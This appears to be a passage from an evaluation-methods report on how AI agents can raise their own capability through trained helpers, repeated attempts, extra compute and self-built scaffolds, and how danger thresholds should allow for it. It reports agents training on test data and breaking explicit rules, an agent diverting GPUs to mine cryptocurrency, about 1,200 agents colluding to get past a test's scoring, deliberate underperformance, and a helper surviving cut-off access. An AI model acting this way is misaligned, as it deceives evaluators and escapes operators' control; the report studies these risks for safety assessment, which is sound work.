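Rank and colleagues had a language model check each run for cheating. It raised 23 flags for using test data across five of the agents they added later. Some trained on the test questions themselves, and others wrote training examples that copied or closely followed them. One agent, Kimi K2.5, submitted an official instruction-tuned model after its own attempts failed. GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted early in one run that it must not use OpenAI's models to generate training data, then used them for this about four and a half hours later. The rule had probably dropped out of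 its context by then.

The instructions forbade all of this, so these runs are evidence of what agents do without being asked. Some of the violations were accidental, because the function-calling benchmark stores its test questions under the label "train" and GPT-5.1 Codex Max often failed to notice. Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents break the rules more often, because Opus 4.6 had both the highest score and the most flags, 12 in 84 runs. But Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest score, 21.6%, and no flags.

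A breach that the checker misses makes the agent look better at training than it is. The 89% on function calling is reliable only if the checker was right about that run, since the same agent repeatedly trained on that benchmark's test data. A breach that the checker catches makes the agent look worse than it is, because the run receives the untrained model's score. Opus received 12 flags in total, eight of them for HumanEval, on which it had 12 runs. If each of those eight flags belonged to a different run and the flagged runs received about 12.8%, the four clean runs must have averaged roughly 48% to produce the published average of 24.7%.

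Neither the inflated score nor the penalised one measures how well the agent can train a model. An evaluator should keep both scores, then block access to the test data and repeat the flagged runs.

The ban on ready-made models makes sense in a test of training skill, but a deployed agent may not be under one. It could download the official model, which already averages 51.1%, and fine-tune it. The best helper an agent can obtain may therefore be much better than the best one it can train from a base model.

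### Reinforcement learning and SIA

Reinforcement learning can train a model without the good example answers that supervised fine-tuning needs, if the agent can build a pipeline that runs the model, scores its attempts and feeds the scores back into training. *Agent^2 RL-Bench*, by Chen, Yang and colleagues, gives agents six post-training tasks on three levels, from fixed questions marked by rules to tasks where the model must act in an environment while it is learning. On ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, one agent raised the model's score from 5.97 to 93.28 by training it on examples and then letting it practise. On DeepSearchQA, a set of research questions, the gain was 2.75 points, which could be due to chance.

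Replacing the language model that did the engineering, while keeping its scaffold, raised the gain on interactive tasks from almost nothing to 78 points. One agent's failure is therefore weak evidence that the next will fail. Within the fixed budgets, supervised training usually gave the best final result, and reinforcement learning did so only on ALFWorld.

In *SIA*, a paper from Hexo Labs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 improves an agent built on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. Sonnet first rewrites the agent's scaffold, then trains the model's weights when progress stalls, choosing the training method itself. Since Sonnet's own weights stay the same, gpt-oss-120b is in effect its helper model.

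| Task | Start | After scaffold changes | After weight updates | Share of total gain from weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying Chinese criminal charges (accuracy) | 13.5% | 50.0% | 70.1% | 36% |
| Speeding up a GPU program (1,500 ÷ running time) | 0.105 | 0.120 | 1.475 | 99% |
| Cleaning up gene-expression data (quality, maximum 1) | 0.048 | 0.241 | 0.289 | 20% |

The GPU task shows why training can help where scaffold changes don't. Most programs the model wrote were slow or failed to compile, so an ordinary average over attempts would have taught it little. Sonnet chose a method that weights attempt $i$ by

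$$w_i \propto e^{r_i/\beta},$$

where $r_i$ is its score and a smaller $\beta$ concentrates the training on the best attempts. The model learned from its few good programs, and running time fell from 12,483 microseconds to 1,017.

The other two results are weaker evidence for training. During training on the legal task, the model's attempts ran against the test set, so the 70.1% is not a held-out score. On the gene data, the improvement came from two lines of code that turn negative values into zero and round the rest to whole numbers. A person could have put those two lines in the scaffold, although the Hexo Labs team presents them as knowledge the scaffold could not supply.

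The shares in the last column also depend on the order in which the changes were made. Scaffold changes always came first, when easy gains were still available. The team did not test weight updates alone, or further scaffold changes with the same computing power. It also did not report how well Sonnet would have done the tasks itself. If Sonnet could already match the trained model, the training made the work cheaper without letting the whole system do anything new.

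### From a better helper to a better agent

None of these benchmarks measures whether an agent becomes more capable after training a helper. *LAGO* (2026) comes closer by listing CODESKILL, in which a trained 4-billion-parameter model manages saved skills for a larger frozen model. CODESKILL scored between 57.3 and 66.0 on 150 tasks, but measuring the small model's contribution would also require the frozen model's score without it.

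A simple calculation gives a limit. Suppose a task succeeds only if $n$ steps all succeed, and step $i$ succeeds with probability $p_i$ whatever happened in the others. Then

$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n.$$

If a helper raises the success rate of one step from $p$ to $p'$, the overall success rate rises by a factor of $p'/p$. For example, if a project has four steps with success rates of 90%, 80%, 70% and 60%, the agent completes $0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.7 \times 0.6 = 30.2\%$ of such projects. A helper that raises the third step from 70% to 90% increases this to 38.9%, a factor of 1.29. The helper's performance on other kinds of work doesn't affect this factor, because the agent uses it only for that step. A perfect helper for that step would multiply overall success by $1/0.7 = 1.43$.

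The gain is much harder to detect in the whole project than in the third step alone. For the measured gain to be twice its standard error, an evaluator needs about 30 trials of the third step with each setup, or about 240 complete projects with each. It takes less testing to measure the step, multiply to estimate the gain for the whole project, and check that estimate with a smaller number of complete projects.

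Such surprises are likely when steps depend on each other. *LAGO* fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter model to split tasks into parts for other agents. The trained model gave the parts clearer names, which made agents easier to find and reuse, but it sometimes defined a part so narrowly that no agent handled the unusual cases. The model might then score better on a test of the splitting step even though the complete task would fail.

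An evaluator should therefore compare complete runs in which the agent has the trained helper, the same small model before training, or no helper. Another run should give the agent a stronger model for the same step. As with scaffold rewriting, the resources used for training should count against the agent's budget.

### When to train and when to call a stronger model

A helper is most useful when it improves a step that comes up many times. If the 70% step occurs five times in a project and must succeed each time, improving it to 90% raises the chance that all five succeed from 17% to 59%, a factor of 3.5. In practice the factor may be smaller or larger, because a model that fails on one occurrence tends to fail on similar ones.

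The agent also needs an easy way to check answers while it trains the helper. If it can still check answers during the real task, it needs the helper less, because it may just retry failed steps. If a step succeeds 70% of the time, three independent attempts will include at least one success 97% of the time. The helper mainly saves time when the agent can retry like this, and adds more ability when answers are available for the training data but not for the real task.

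Training can help a model with narrow, repetitive work such as legal classification. Thoughtworks' *Putting NVIDIA Nemotron 3.5 Lightning to the test* reports that a few hours of training on eight H100s raised an open model's score from 35% to 77% on a benchmark for identifying what a court decided. Its scores on general tests changed by no more than 1.5 points. A second version, trained for healthcare, improved much less, from 64% to 69% answer accuracy. Thoughtworks was an early-access partner of Nvidia, and its engineers did the training, so these results show how much a helper model can gain but not whether an agent could train one alone.

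Whether the training pays for itself depends on how often the agent uses the helper. If training costs $F$ and each call costs $c_{\text{helper}}$ instead of $c_{\text{strong}}$, the agent saves money after

$$N = \frac{F}{c_{\text{strong}} - c_{\text{helper}}}$$

calls. At PostTrainBench's prices, a successful run might cost $35. If a call to the stronger model costs 2 cents and a call to the helper 0.1 cents, training breaks even after about 1,800 calls, or later if the first attempt fails.

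Calling a stronger model is simpler than training a helper for steps that occur only a few dozen times or that need broad reasoning. The AIME scores suggest that small models gain little at such reasoning from a few hours of training. A helper also adds less over a stronger model. If the stronger model succeeds at a step 88% of the time, a helper that succeeds 90% of the time multiplies overall success by only 1.02.

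If the deployed agent can call a stronger model, an evaluator should test that model first, which can be done in an afternoon. Testing only that model is risky when the operators plan to limit the agent by cutting off its access to other models, because a helper the agent has already trained and stored on its own GPUs would keep working.

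## Measuring what extra compute and extra copies add

An agent can also gain ability by spending more compute on the task, without building anything. It can work longer in a single run, start again after a failure, or split its attempts among parallel copies. Copies that work separately have the same chance of success as one agent making the same number of attempts in a row, but they finish sooner. In a longer run, by contrast, the agent keeps what it has learned so far, so evaluators need to measure longer runs and repeated attempts separately.

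### Repeated attempts

If an agent succeeds at a task with probability $p$, the probability that at least one of $k$ independent attempts succeeds is $1 - (1 - p)^k$. An agent that succeeds 5% of the time can look harmless in a test that allows one attempt per task, even though at least one of 50 copies working independently would succeed about 92% of the time.

The formula is inaccurate when attempts tend to fail on the same problems. Attempts by the same model often do, because the model has the same gaps in its knowledge every time. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* gives a small example from an older model, GPT-5 Pro, which solved six of 48 very hard mathematics problems in each of two runs. If the model had had a one-in-eight chance of solving each problem in each run, the two runs together would have solved about 11 different problems. They solved eight, because four of the six were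 the same in both runs.

The gain from repeated attempts depends on how an agent's success rate varies across tasks, as well as on its average. Suppose an agent solves 5% of a set of tasks on one attempt each. If it has a 5% chance on every attempt at every task, fifty attempts per task will solve about 92% of the set. If it always solves 5% of the tasks and never solves the rest, fifty attempts will still solve only 5%. Most real benchmarks fall between these cases, so calculating the gain from the average alone, as in the first case, overstates it whenever some tasks are harder than others.

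Evaluators can avoid the mistake by estimating the gain task by task. They run each task $n$ times, count the successes $c$, and work out the chance that $k$ of those runs, picked at random, include at least one success:

$$\text{pass@}k = \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{tasks}} \left[ 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k} \right].$$

A task with 3 successes in 12 runs has a pass@5 of 84%. The method can't be used to calculate pass@$k$ when $k$ is larger than the number of runs, $n$, so measuring the effect of 50 attempts requires at least 50 runs of every task.

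### Paying for more attempts at open problems

The Erdős problems are questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularized. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom tested five models on 68 of these conjectures that were still unsolved in August 2026. Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing the problems, chose the ones he thought most interesting and difficult. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), he estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a program can check.

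Each model had one attempt at each of the 68 conjectures, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

A pricing error gave Astra more than its intended budget. OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so the testers metered its spending at an older model's prices, which were about half as high. Astra's failed attempts actually cost $545 to $572 each. In the same run, Astra also disproved a third conjecture for $405, but Adamczewski and Bloom left that result out of the score. The same set of attempts therefore produced two solutions within $300 and three within about $570.

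They then made further attempts with Astra, with larger budgets and some changes to the agent's setup. Across all attempts, it solved five conjectures at least once:

| Conjecture | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| No. 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| No. 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| No. 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| No. 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| No. 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
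| 56 others | 0 of 172 | |

The outcomes of attempts on the same conjecture were clearly correlated. Overall, 14 of 192 attempts (7.3%) succeeded. If every attempt had had that chance of success, Astra would have solved about 13 of the 61 conjectures in the table, and six successes in six attempts on any one conjecture would have been almost impossible.

Additional spending produced more solutions, but each cost much more. The benchmark run cost roughly $20,000, or $10,000 per solution. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, so the three additional solutions cost about $67,000 each. The comparison is rough because the extra attempts varied in budget and setup, and Epoch AI stresses that they are not a benchmark score. A planned search might also have spent less on conjectures that Astra had already solved.

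The 172 failures still leave room for further gains. With no successes in that many attempts, the average success rate is probably below 1.7% (the upper end of a 95% interval). If the rate were 1.7% on every conjecture, fifty attempts would still give a 58% chance of solving any given one. Fifty attempts at all 56 conjectures, at $300 each, would cost $840,000. That is a lot for an academic test but not for a large AI company. At OpenAI, researchers at the 90th percentile already use more than $7,000 of model computation a day, enough for 23 such attempts.

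Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026. Many of the solutions came from a single release of over 700 proofs by OpenAI. The count doesn't isolate the effect of compute, because the solvers used other methods and budgets. But the total passed Astra's five within two months, so an evaluator would have been wrong to treat that score as a limit on what anyone could solve.

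### Recognising the right answer

In the Erdős tests, a program could check whether a proof was correct. Many tasks have no such checker, and one that makes mistakes can remove most of the benefit of extra attempts.

Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of a right answer on each attempt. Its checker accepts every right answer but also accepts 5% of wrong ones, and the agent stops at the first answer accepted. On each attempt, the checker accepts a right answer with probability 5% and a wrong one with probability $0.95 \times 0.05 = 4.75\%$. The first accepted answer is therefore right with probability

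$$\frac{5}{5 + 4.75} = 51\%.$$

Fifty attempts will almost certainly produce an accepted answer, but the chance that it is right is 51% instead of 92%. More attempts don't raise that chance, because they produce both more right answers and more wrong answers that pass.

With no checker at all, the agent can take a vote among its copies. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues measured how well this might work with 30 workers on 55 software repairs. A majority vote gets a task right only if fewer than half the workers fail it. In symbols, if $m_i$ of $k$ workers fail task $i$, the vote needs

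$$m_i < k/2.$$

The average worker failed 35.6% of the tasks. At least half the workers failed on 23 of the 55 tasks (42%, 95% interval 29% to 55%). If the failures had been independent, this would have happened on only about four tasks (7%). In every round, there was at least one task that all 30 workers failed.

The pool was an unusually hard test for voting. All the workers came from one model family, fifteen running on Claude Haiku 4.5 and fifteen on the stronger Claude Sonnet, with only small differences in what they were told between rounds. The vote failed any task that every Haiku worker failed, even if every Sonnet worker solved it. The vote seemed to do worse than the average worker, but that difference could be due to chance, and it disappeared when the researchers looked at each model separately.

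They also counted passes and failures instead of letting the workers vote on actual answers. In a real vote, the right answer can win with less than half the votes if the wrong answers all differ. Nobody in the group tested workers running models from different companies, which might make fewer of the same mistakes. An evaluator can test this cheaply by giving several models the same tasks and counting how many models fail each task. The test is worth running if the deployed agent can call models from other companies.

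### Longer runs

If a task takes more work than fits in one short attempt, repeating the attempt will not solve it. In the formula, $p$ is then zero, so the chance of success is zero for every $k$. The Last Ones, AISI's simulated network attack, would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

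The AISI team behind that work has published its methods and results in more detail. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested 12 models across seven benchmarks, with between five and ten models on each. On the five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, they set limits of 5 to 30 million tokens per run, between ten and a thousand times the usual allowance. When a conversation grew too long, the model replaced the older part with a summary and carried on. It could also submit a new answer after a wrong one. The gains depended heavily on the kind of work:

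| Work | Change in budget | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Short cybersecurity tasks | Raised to 10 million tokens or more | About 8% of tasks solved only at this level |
| Software engineering | 1 million to 10 million | Performance up about 25% |
| Expert questions across academic fields | 1 million to 5 million | Performance up about 22% |
| Medical conversations | Raised to 10 million | No further gain beyond the usual budget |

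AISI's explanation is that compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and little where feedback is weak or absent.

A larger budget also changes the estimated time horizon, which AISI defines as the length of task a model completes 80% of the time, a stricter standard than METR's usual 50%. For the strongest models on AISI's cybersecurity tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour estimate is uncertain because it may be longer than any task the models attempted. An earlier AISI description of these tasks gave the length of the longest as 12 hours.

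Longer tasks do need more tokens. AISI found that the fewest tokens $T$ any agent needed to solve a task rose with the time $h$ a skilled human would take, roughly as

$$T \propto h^{\alpha}, \qquad 0.7 \le \alpha \le 1.0.$$

The horizon grew only about sevenfold when the token budget grew 20-fold. If tokens were the only obstacle, the larger budget would have allowed tasks at least 20 times as long. The strongest models therefore probably fail many of the longer tasks for other reasons, and giving them still more tokens would help less than the formula suggests.

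Newer models make better use of a large token budget. Among models from the past year, the horizon rose about 60% more steeply from one model to the next when AISI measured it at 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million. An evaluator who keeps the same small budget from year to year will therefore miss more and more of what the models can do. But newer models did worse than their predecessors on about 10% to 30% of tasks.

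McFadyen and colleagues also compared long runs with parallel ones using the same total budget. Parallel attempts helped most on medical and academic questions, which the models answered without tools, and least on tasks where each action changed files or other parts of the environment that later steps relied on. An evaluator can make the same comparison for any agent. If a run of one million tokens succeeds 10% of the time, ten independent runs have a 65% chance of at least one success. A single run of ten million tokens is the better use of the budget only if it succeeds more than 65% of the time, or if nobody can tell which of the ten short runs succeeded.

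In half of the main runs, the researchers told the model whether each answer was correct, and in the rest they told it only that its answer had been saved. Correctness feedback made the most difference on the academic questions and on SWE-Bench Pro. All the cybersecurity runs included it, which is realistic for an attacker who can see whether a break-in worked but too generous for many research tasks. Evaluators should give the agent the feedback it will have in deployment, as listed in the "score" row of the inventory.

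If performance stops rising as the budget grows, the setup may have reached its best performance, or a cap on the number of turns, a time limit or a poor summary of earlier work may be holding the agent back. Evaluators should lift those limits and improve the summary before concluding that more compute wouldn't help.

### Five ways to improve on eight GPU-hours

A deployed agent can both make more attempts and change its setup. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest evaluation of what such an agent could do with a fixed amount of compute. The paper's hypothetical attacker has a model and a small compute budget but no outside help, such as advice from an expert or a stronger model. An agent trying to improve itself alone would be in much the same position.

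The model was Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model with 32 billion parameters. The main tasks were security puzzles from a competition for high-school students, in which the agent has to find a hidden piece of text. The researchers kept 54 puzzles for developing improvements and 36 for the final test. They allowed eight hours on one H100 GPU, at a cost of under $36, and tried five ways to use them:

| Way to improve | When the agent uses the compute | Result |
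|---|---|---|
| More attempts | During the task | Large gains that shrank as attempts increased |
| More steps per attempt | During the task | Gains that also shrank, partly because the agent got stuck repeating itself |
| Revising the prompt after each failure | During the task | The largest gain, ahead of simple repetition |
| Fine-tuning on its own successes | Beforehand | Better results on unseen puzzles from only 33 examples |
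| Redesigning its own workflow | Beforehand | A better score on single attempts, with large swings during the search |

The original agent solved an average of 58% of the test puzzles with one attempt of up to 20 steps. The best method improved this score by more than 40%, to above 81%.

This gain is measured against a single attempt, so the gain over a careful evaluation would be smaller. Wei and colleagues list several company and government evaluations that already allowed ten or more attempts. OpenAI allowed 12 for its o3 model, and Anthropic allowed 30 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Such scores already include the gain from extra attempts, but they would have missed the additional gain from revising the prompt rather than simply repeating the attempt. None of the earlier evaluations in the list tested prompt revision, fine-tuning or workflow changes.

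The fine-tuning results also show that with longer training, the model did better on a single attempt at the development puzzles. But its attempts became more alike, and it solved fewer puzzles when it had many tries. An evaluator who measured only single attempts would have preferred the longer training, although the shorter training was more useful to an agent with enough compute for many tries.

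Repeated attempts and prompt revision require a task that the agent can restart from the same point. The agent can restart a puzzle on its own computer, but a real target may react to a failed attack and become harder to reach. The agent may therefore have only one chance at a real target and would have to improve beforehand. Fine-tuning and workflow changes make that possible, but they used more compute, so a budget of eight GPU-hours favoured the methods that depend on retrying. Wei and colleagues recommend assessing targets that allow retries separately from those that may not.

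The exact size of the gain probably doesn't apply to current agents. The model is old, the puzzles are fairly easy, and each of the 36 is worth almost three percentage points. A stronger model would have little room to improve on the same puzzles but could gain more on harder ones. The procedure is easier to reuse. An evaluator can fix a budget, try each method the agent could use, and report the best score at each budget level. The researchers tested the methods mostly one at a time, so combining them might raise the score further.

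### Agents using resources nobody gave them

In all these experiments, people decided how much compute the agents had. Agents have also used resources that nobody assigned to them. *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report from an Alibaba-affiliated team on an agent model called ROME, says that during training the agent diverted GPUs without being told to, and used them to mine cryptocurrency rather than to improve itself. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that the company had meant to keep apart pooled their findings while trying to get past a test's scoring. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that they reached milestones none could have reached alone.

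In both cases, agents did something they weren't asked to do, which makes it harder to assume that an agent will stay within its assigned budget. Neither case shows an agent taking compute to become more capable.

The July case also matters for measurement because the formula for repeated attempts assumes that copies don't affect one another. The factors discussed so far suggest that copies will do worse than the formula predicts, but copies that share their findings can do better, because they can avoid repeating one another's failures. If the inventory shows that deployed copies could reach a common folder or message channel, the evaluator should test them as a group with access to it, as well as individually.

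## Setting a threshold that allows for self-driven gains

A capability threshold that ignores self-elicitation is too high, unless the developer has already left enough room below the danger level for some other reason. The right correction is to lower the threshold by the net gain from self-elicitation, not the gross gain.

Let $D$ be the score at which an agent becomes dangerous, and let $g$ be the net gain, here the most that the agent can add to the best score its evaluators got. An agent that scored $S_{\text{test}}$ in the evaluation can then reach $S_{\text{test}} + g$ in use. For the alarm to sound in time, the threshold $L$ has to satisfy

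$$L \le D - g.$$

In an example evaluation protocol that METR published in 2024, evaluators raise the measured score to allow for some months of further elicitation, then compare the result with the danger level. Lowering the threshold instead also works, but a developer who does both counts the same gain twice.

The measured score also varies by chance. Under METR's protocol, a developer who needs to be 95% confident that a model is below the threshold either repeats the tasks until the whole confidence interval is below the threshold or treats the model as having crossed it.

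The gain $g$ depends on what the agent can do with everything it can access. Whether the agent would improve itself without being asked affects how likely the danger is, but not $g$, because an operator or someone who stole the agent could always ask it to.

### Gross gain and net gain

A hypothetical agent scores 40 in a minimal scaffold, 52 in the best scaffold the evaluators tried, and 55 in a scaffold it built for itself. Its gross gain is 15 points (55 − 40) and its net gain is 3 (55 − 52). With a hypothetical danger level of 60, the threshold for scores in the evaluators' best scaffold is 57 (60 − 3), and the agent is 5 points below it.

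Evaluators who had tested only the minimal scaffold would have to subtract all 15 points, because their net gain equals the gross gain. Their threshold would be 45 and their measured score 40, which again leaves a margin of 5 points. Comparing the score from one evaluation with the threshold from the other causes errors. Comparing 52 with a threshold of 45 raises a false alarm, while comparing 40 with a threshold of 57 overstates the margin as 17 points.

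The net gain can also be zero. In HarnessDev, Claude Opus 4.8 did not beat the human-made scaffolds for coding and web research, so an evaluator who had used those scaffolds would have no gain to subtract. Opus did beat the human reference on machine-learning experiments, so a threshold for AI research may need a larger allowance than one for ordinary software work, even for the same agent.

Evaluators should estimate $g$ with an agent close to the threshold, because the gain changes with the model. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) observed that larger models often benefit more from this kind of work. If that holds here, the hypothetical agent's successor might score 57 in the evaluation and then add 5 points instead of 3, taking it past 60.

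### Compute-equivalent gain

An evaluator can't subtract three points on a coding benchmark from a threshold for cyberattacks. Davidson and colleagues tried to solve this problem by expressing every improvement as an amount of training compute. If a model trained with compute $C$ performs as well after an improvement as an unimproved model trained with compute $C'$, then

$$\text{compute-equivalent gain} = \frac{C'}{C}.$$

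They calculated this from other researchers' published results. In one example, training a checking model on each step of a mathematical solution, instead of only on the final answer, raised accuracy by 8 points. Using 200 times as much training compute had raised it by 20 points. If accuracy rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute, the improvement was worth

$$200^{8/20} \approx 8$$

times the compute. Most of the techniques they reviewed were worth more than 5 times, and some more than 20 times, while any fine-tuning typically cost under 1% of the original training. They suggested that developers bring in protective measures at levels of capability below the dangerous one.

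Davidson and colleagues explain that the unit works poorly for agents. A model without a scaffold can't run code or browse the web however much compute is used to train it, so for many agent tasks no value of $C'$ exists. Where a value does exist, different methods can give very different estimates. For a model fine-tuned on carefully cleaned scientific papers, a direct comparison on a mathematics benchmark gave a gain of more than 67 times, while the logarithmic formula gave 1,700. Adding a majority vote raised the formula's estimate to 1.2 million. Davidson and colleagues called some of these figures implausibly high.

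Researchers still use compute-equivalent gain to study training methods. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* puts the gain from training early models to reason step by step at around 10 times, with estimates from 1 to 100. Such a figure is hard to convert into a date because the rate of software progress is uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that better software cuts the compute needed for a given capability about tenfold each year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times. At the central rate, a gain of 5 times equals about 8 months of software progress. It equals 28 months at the low end of the interval and 5 months at the high end.

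### METR's 2024 measurement

In 2024, METR measured gains on agent tasks to help decide how large a safety margin should be. It used 195 fairly easy tasks in 12 families, from repairing servers to answering science questions. The base version of GPT-4 succeeded 5% of the time in a simple scaffold. The version OpenAI released in June 2023, which had received further training, succeeded 30% of the time in the same scaffold.

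METR then gave the agent more tools and improved its prompts. It also had the agent propose eight actions at every step and used a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, to choose among them. The success rate rose 8 points to 38%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

An evaluator starting from the base model would have recorded a gain of 33 points, compared with 8 for one starting from OpenAI's released version. METR tentatively concluded that dramatic improvements are hard to find once a developer has competently trained a model to act as an agent, though it still expected substantial room for improvement. METR had picked tasks on which its agents were likely to differ, which could have exaggerated the gains, but it could fine-tune the model only through OpenAI's public service, which could have hidden some of them.

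The figures are out of date because they come from GPT-4 with a budget of 500,000 tokens per task. A success rate on a mixed set of tasks is also a poor unit for a threshold, because it depends on which tasks are in the set. METR's protocol of the same year already converted scores into the length of task an agent could handle. This length, called the time horizon, has since become METR's main measure.

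### Converting a gain into time horizon

To find a time horizon, evaluators fit a curve to an agent's successes and failures, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. The curve predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the time a skilled human needs. It can be written as

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/H)^{\beta}},$$

where $t$ is the length of the task, $H$ is the 50% time horizon and $\beta$ measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Gains on this scale are ratios. If a self-built setup multiplies the horizon by $r$ and danger begins at a horizon of $D$ hours, the threshold is $D/r$. When horizons double every $T$ months, the alarm comes earlier by

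$$T \log_2 r \text{ months}.$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that danger begins at 40 hours and the net gain is 1.5 times. The threshold then moves to $40/1.5 \approx 27$ hours, and with a doubling time of four months, models reach it 2.3 months earlier. METR's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report* compares that model with a recent trend that doubles every four months and a longer-term trend that doubles every seven. The table applies both doubling times to several invented gains.

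| Net gain in horizon | Threshold if danger begins at 40 hours | Earlier by, at four-month doubling | Earlier by, at seven-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 33 hours | 1.1 months | 1.8 months |
| 1.5 times | 27 hours | 2.3 months | 4.1 months |
| 2 times | 20 hours | 4.0 months | 7.0 months |
| 3 times | 13 hours | 6.3 months | 11.1 months |

Most experiments on self-built scaffolds report points, not horizons. If the tasks are all of similar length, the curve gives a rough conversion. A rise in success rate from $p$ to $p'$ multiplies the horizon by

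$$r = \left( \frac{p'/(1-p')}{p/(1-p)} \right)^{1/\beta}.$$

For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 30 minutes, which implies that $\beta$ is about 0.8. If the earlier invented scores are treated as percentages, the net gain from 52 to 55 multiplies the horizon by about 1.16, and the gross gain from 40 to 55 multiplies it by about 2.1. If the horizon doubles every four months, an evaluator who subtracted the gross gain by mistake would bring the alarm forward by more than four months instead of less than one.

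A 1.5-fold gain would be hard to measure directly at the danger level. On the same curve, an agent with a 27-hour horizon would succeed on about 42% of 40-hour tasks, and the gain would raise that to 50%. For the difference to be twice its standard error, evaluators would need to run nearly 300 such tasks with each setup. A METR researcher, replying to *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, said METR had too few long tasks to accurately measure the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6.

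Measuring the ratio on shorter tasks is more practical. METR's 95% interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon ran from 75 to 350 minutes, but much of that uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, which affects different agents in much the same way. If two setups of one agent are tested on the same tasks, the ratio between their horizons should therefore be more precise than either horizon. The evaluator then has to assume that the ratio holds for 40-hour tasks. This assumption could easily understate the gain, because saved tools and notes are most useful in long projects.

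### Who elicits more

Some evaluators would expect $g$ to be close to zero, because they already work harder at elicitation than an agent would. METR's comparisons support this view. Besides the tests of Claude Code and Codex with newer models, METR had tried Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4, and saw no major improvement over its own scaffolds. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did much worse in Codex, with an estimated horizon of under an hour. Elaborate scaffolds can also cause new mistakes. In one run with Claude Code, Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan, realised at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway.

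In METR's 2024 study, two popular open-source scaffolds likewise did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one with the same model. If experienced engineers can so easily make an agent worse, an agent's own changes may often do the same. But an agent that can score its changes can discard the bad ones, so frequent failures only slow its search for improvements.

These comparisons are all between scaffolds that people wrote for general use, so none of them tests what an agent could build for one job over several weeks. METR also relied on, but did not verify, OpenAI's statement that it had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically. Even an honest statement can't cover a tool that the agent writes six months later.

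Agents have advantages that could let them overtake the evaluators. They can have more time. METR designed its 2024 protocol for a small team with a few million dollars and about a month, whereas a deployed agent can keep improving its setup for as long as it runs. The best way for an agent to work also may not occur to a person. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* gives an example from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, where agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human experts did. An engineer who modelled a scaffold on human habits might limit those checks and hold the agent back. Finally, an agent can see every failure in its own logs, while evaluators can read only a sample.

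Much of this disagreement depends on whether evaluators let the agent take part. Under METR's protocol, evaluators judge elicitation by whether another team could rapidly and predictably improve the model's results. They can test whether the agent itself could do this by giving the agent their best scaffold, its logs and a budget. Any improvements it finds become part of $S_{\text{test}}$, and $g$ shrinks to what the agent could add with more time or resources than the test allowed. Without that experiment, the claim that $g$ is close to zero is a guess, though a reasonable one for ordinary coding with a well-made scaffold.

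### Human users and the model's own behaviour

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, distinguishes two purposes of elicitation. Human-bounding elicitation puts an upper limit on what a person could achieve by prompting, fine-tuning or scaffolding a model. Generalization-bounding elicitation puts an upper limit on what the model might do if something in its deployment brings out dangerous behaviour that the test did not. In both cases, evaluators use a stand-in that is at least as dangerous as the person or model they are worried about.

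The comparison is fairly simple for human users, because a hundred full-time contractors outnumber the lone terrorists they stand in for and are probably more skilled. If the contractors can't get something from the model, the terrorists probably can't either. For the model's own behaviour, evaluators might train it on similar tasks so that it can't score low merely by holding back.

Self-elicitation falls between the two. The model does the kind of work a human user would do, such as writing tools and changing prompts, but in circumstances the evaluators may not have foreseen. A red team can stand in for a person who orders the agent to improve itself, as long as it can give the same order. If the agent starts by itself, the evaluators have to consider how the model behaves in deployment. A red team made up only of people could miss both cases, because it would measure how well people build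 scaffolds for the agent rather than how well the agent builds its own.

A better stand-in for the deployed agent is a copy that is told to improve itself and given access to everything the deployed agent can reach, with more time or compute than the deployed agent is likely to use. If the copy really tries, this test covers the gains the agent could make with or without being asked. But a model that holds back on purpose could make the setup it builds for itself look useless. Evaluators can check for this by having engineers suggest specific improvements and seeing whether the agent carries them out competently.

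Redwood Research limits its analysis to stationary deployments, where the model and its surroundings stay fixed. For deployments that change, it recommends treating each period as fixed and repeating the evaluation as scaffolds and training methods advance. An agent that rewrites its scaffold changes its own deployment, so the developer has to monitor the agent's changes as well as published research.

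### What an existing margin already covers

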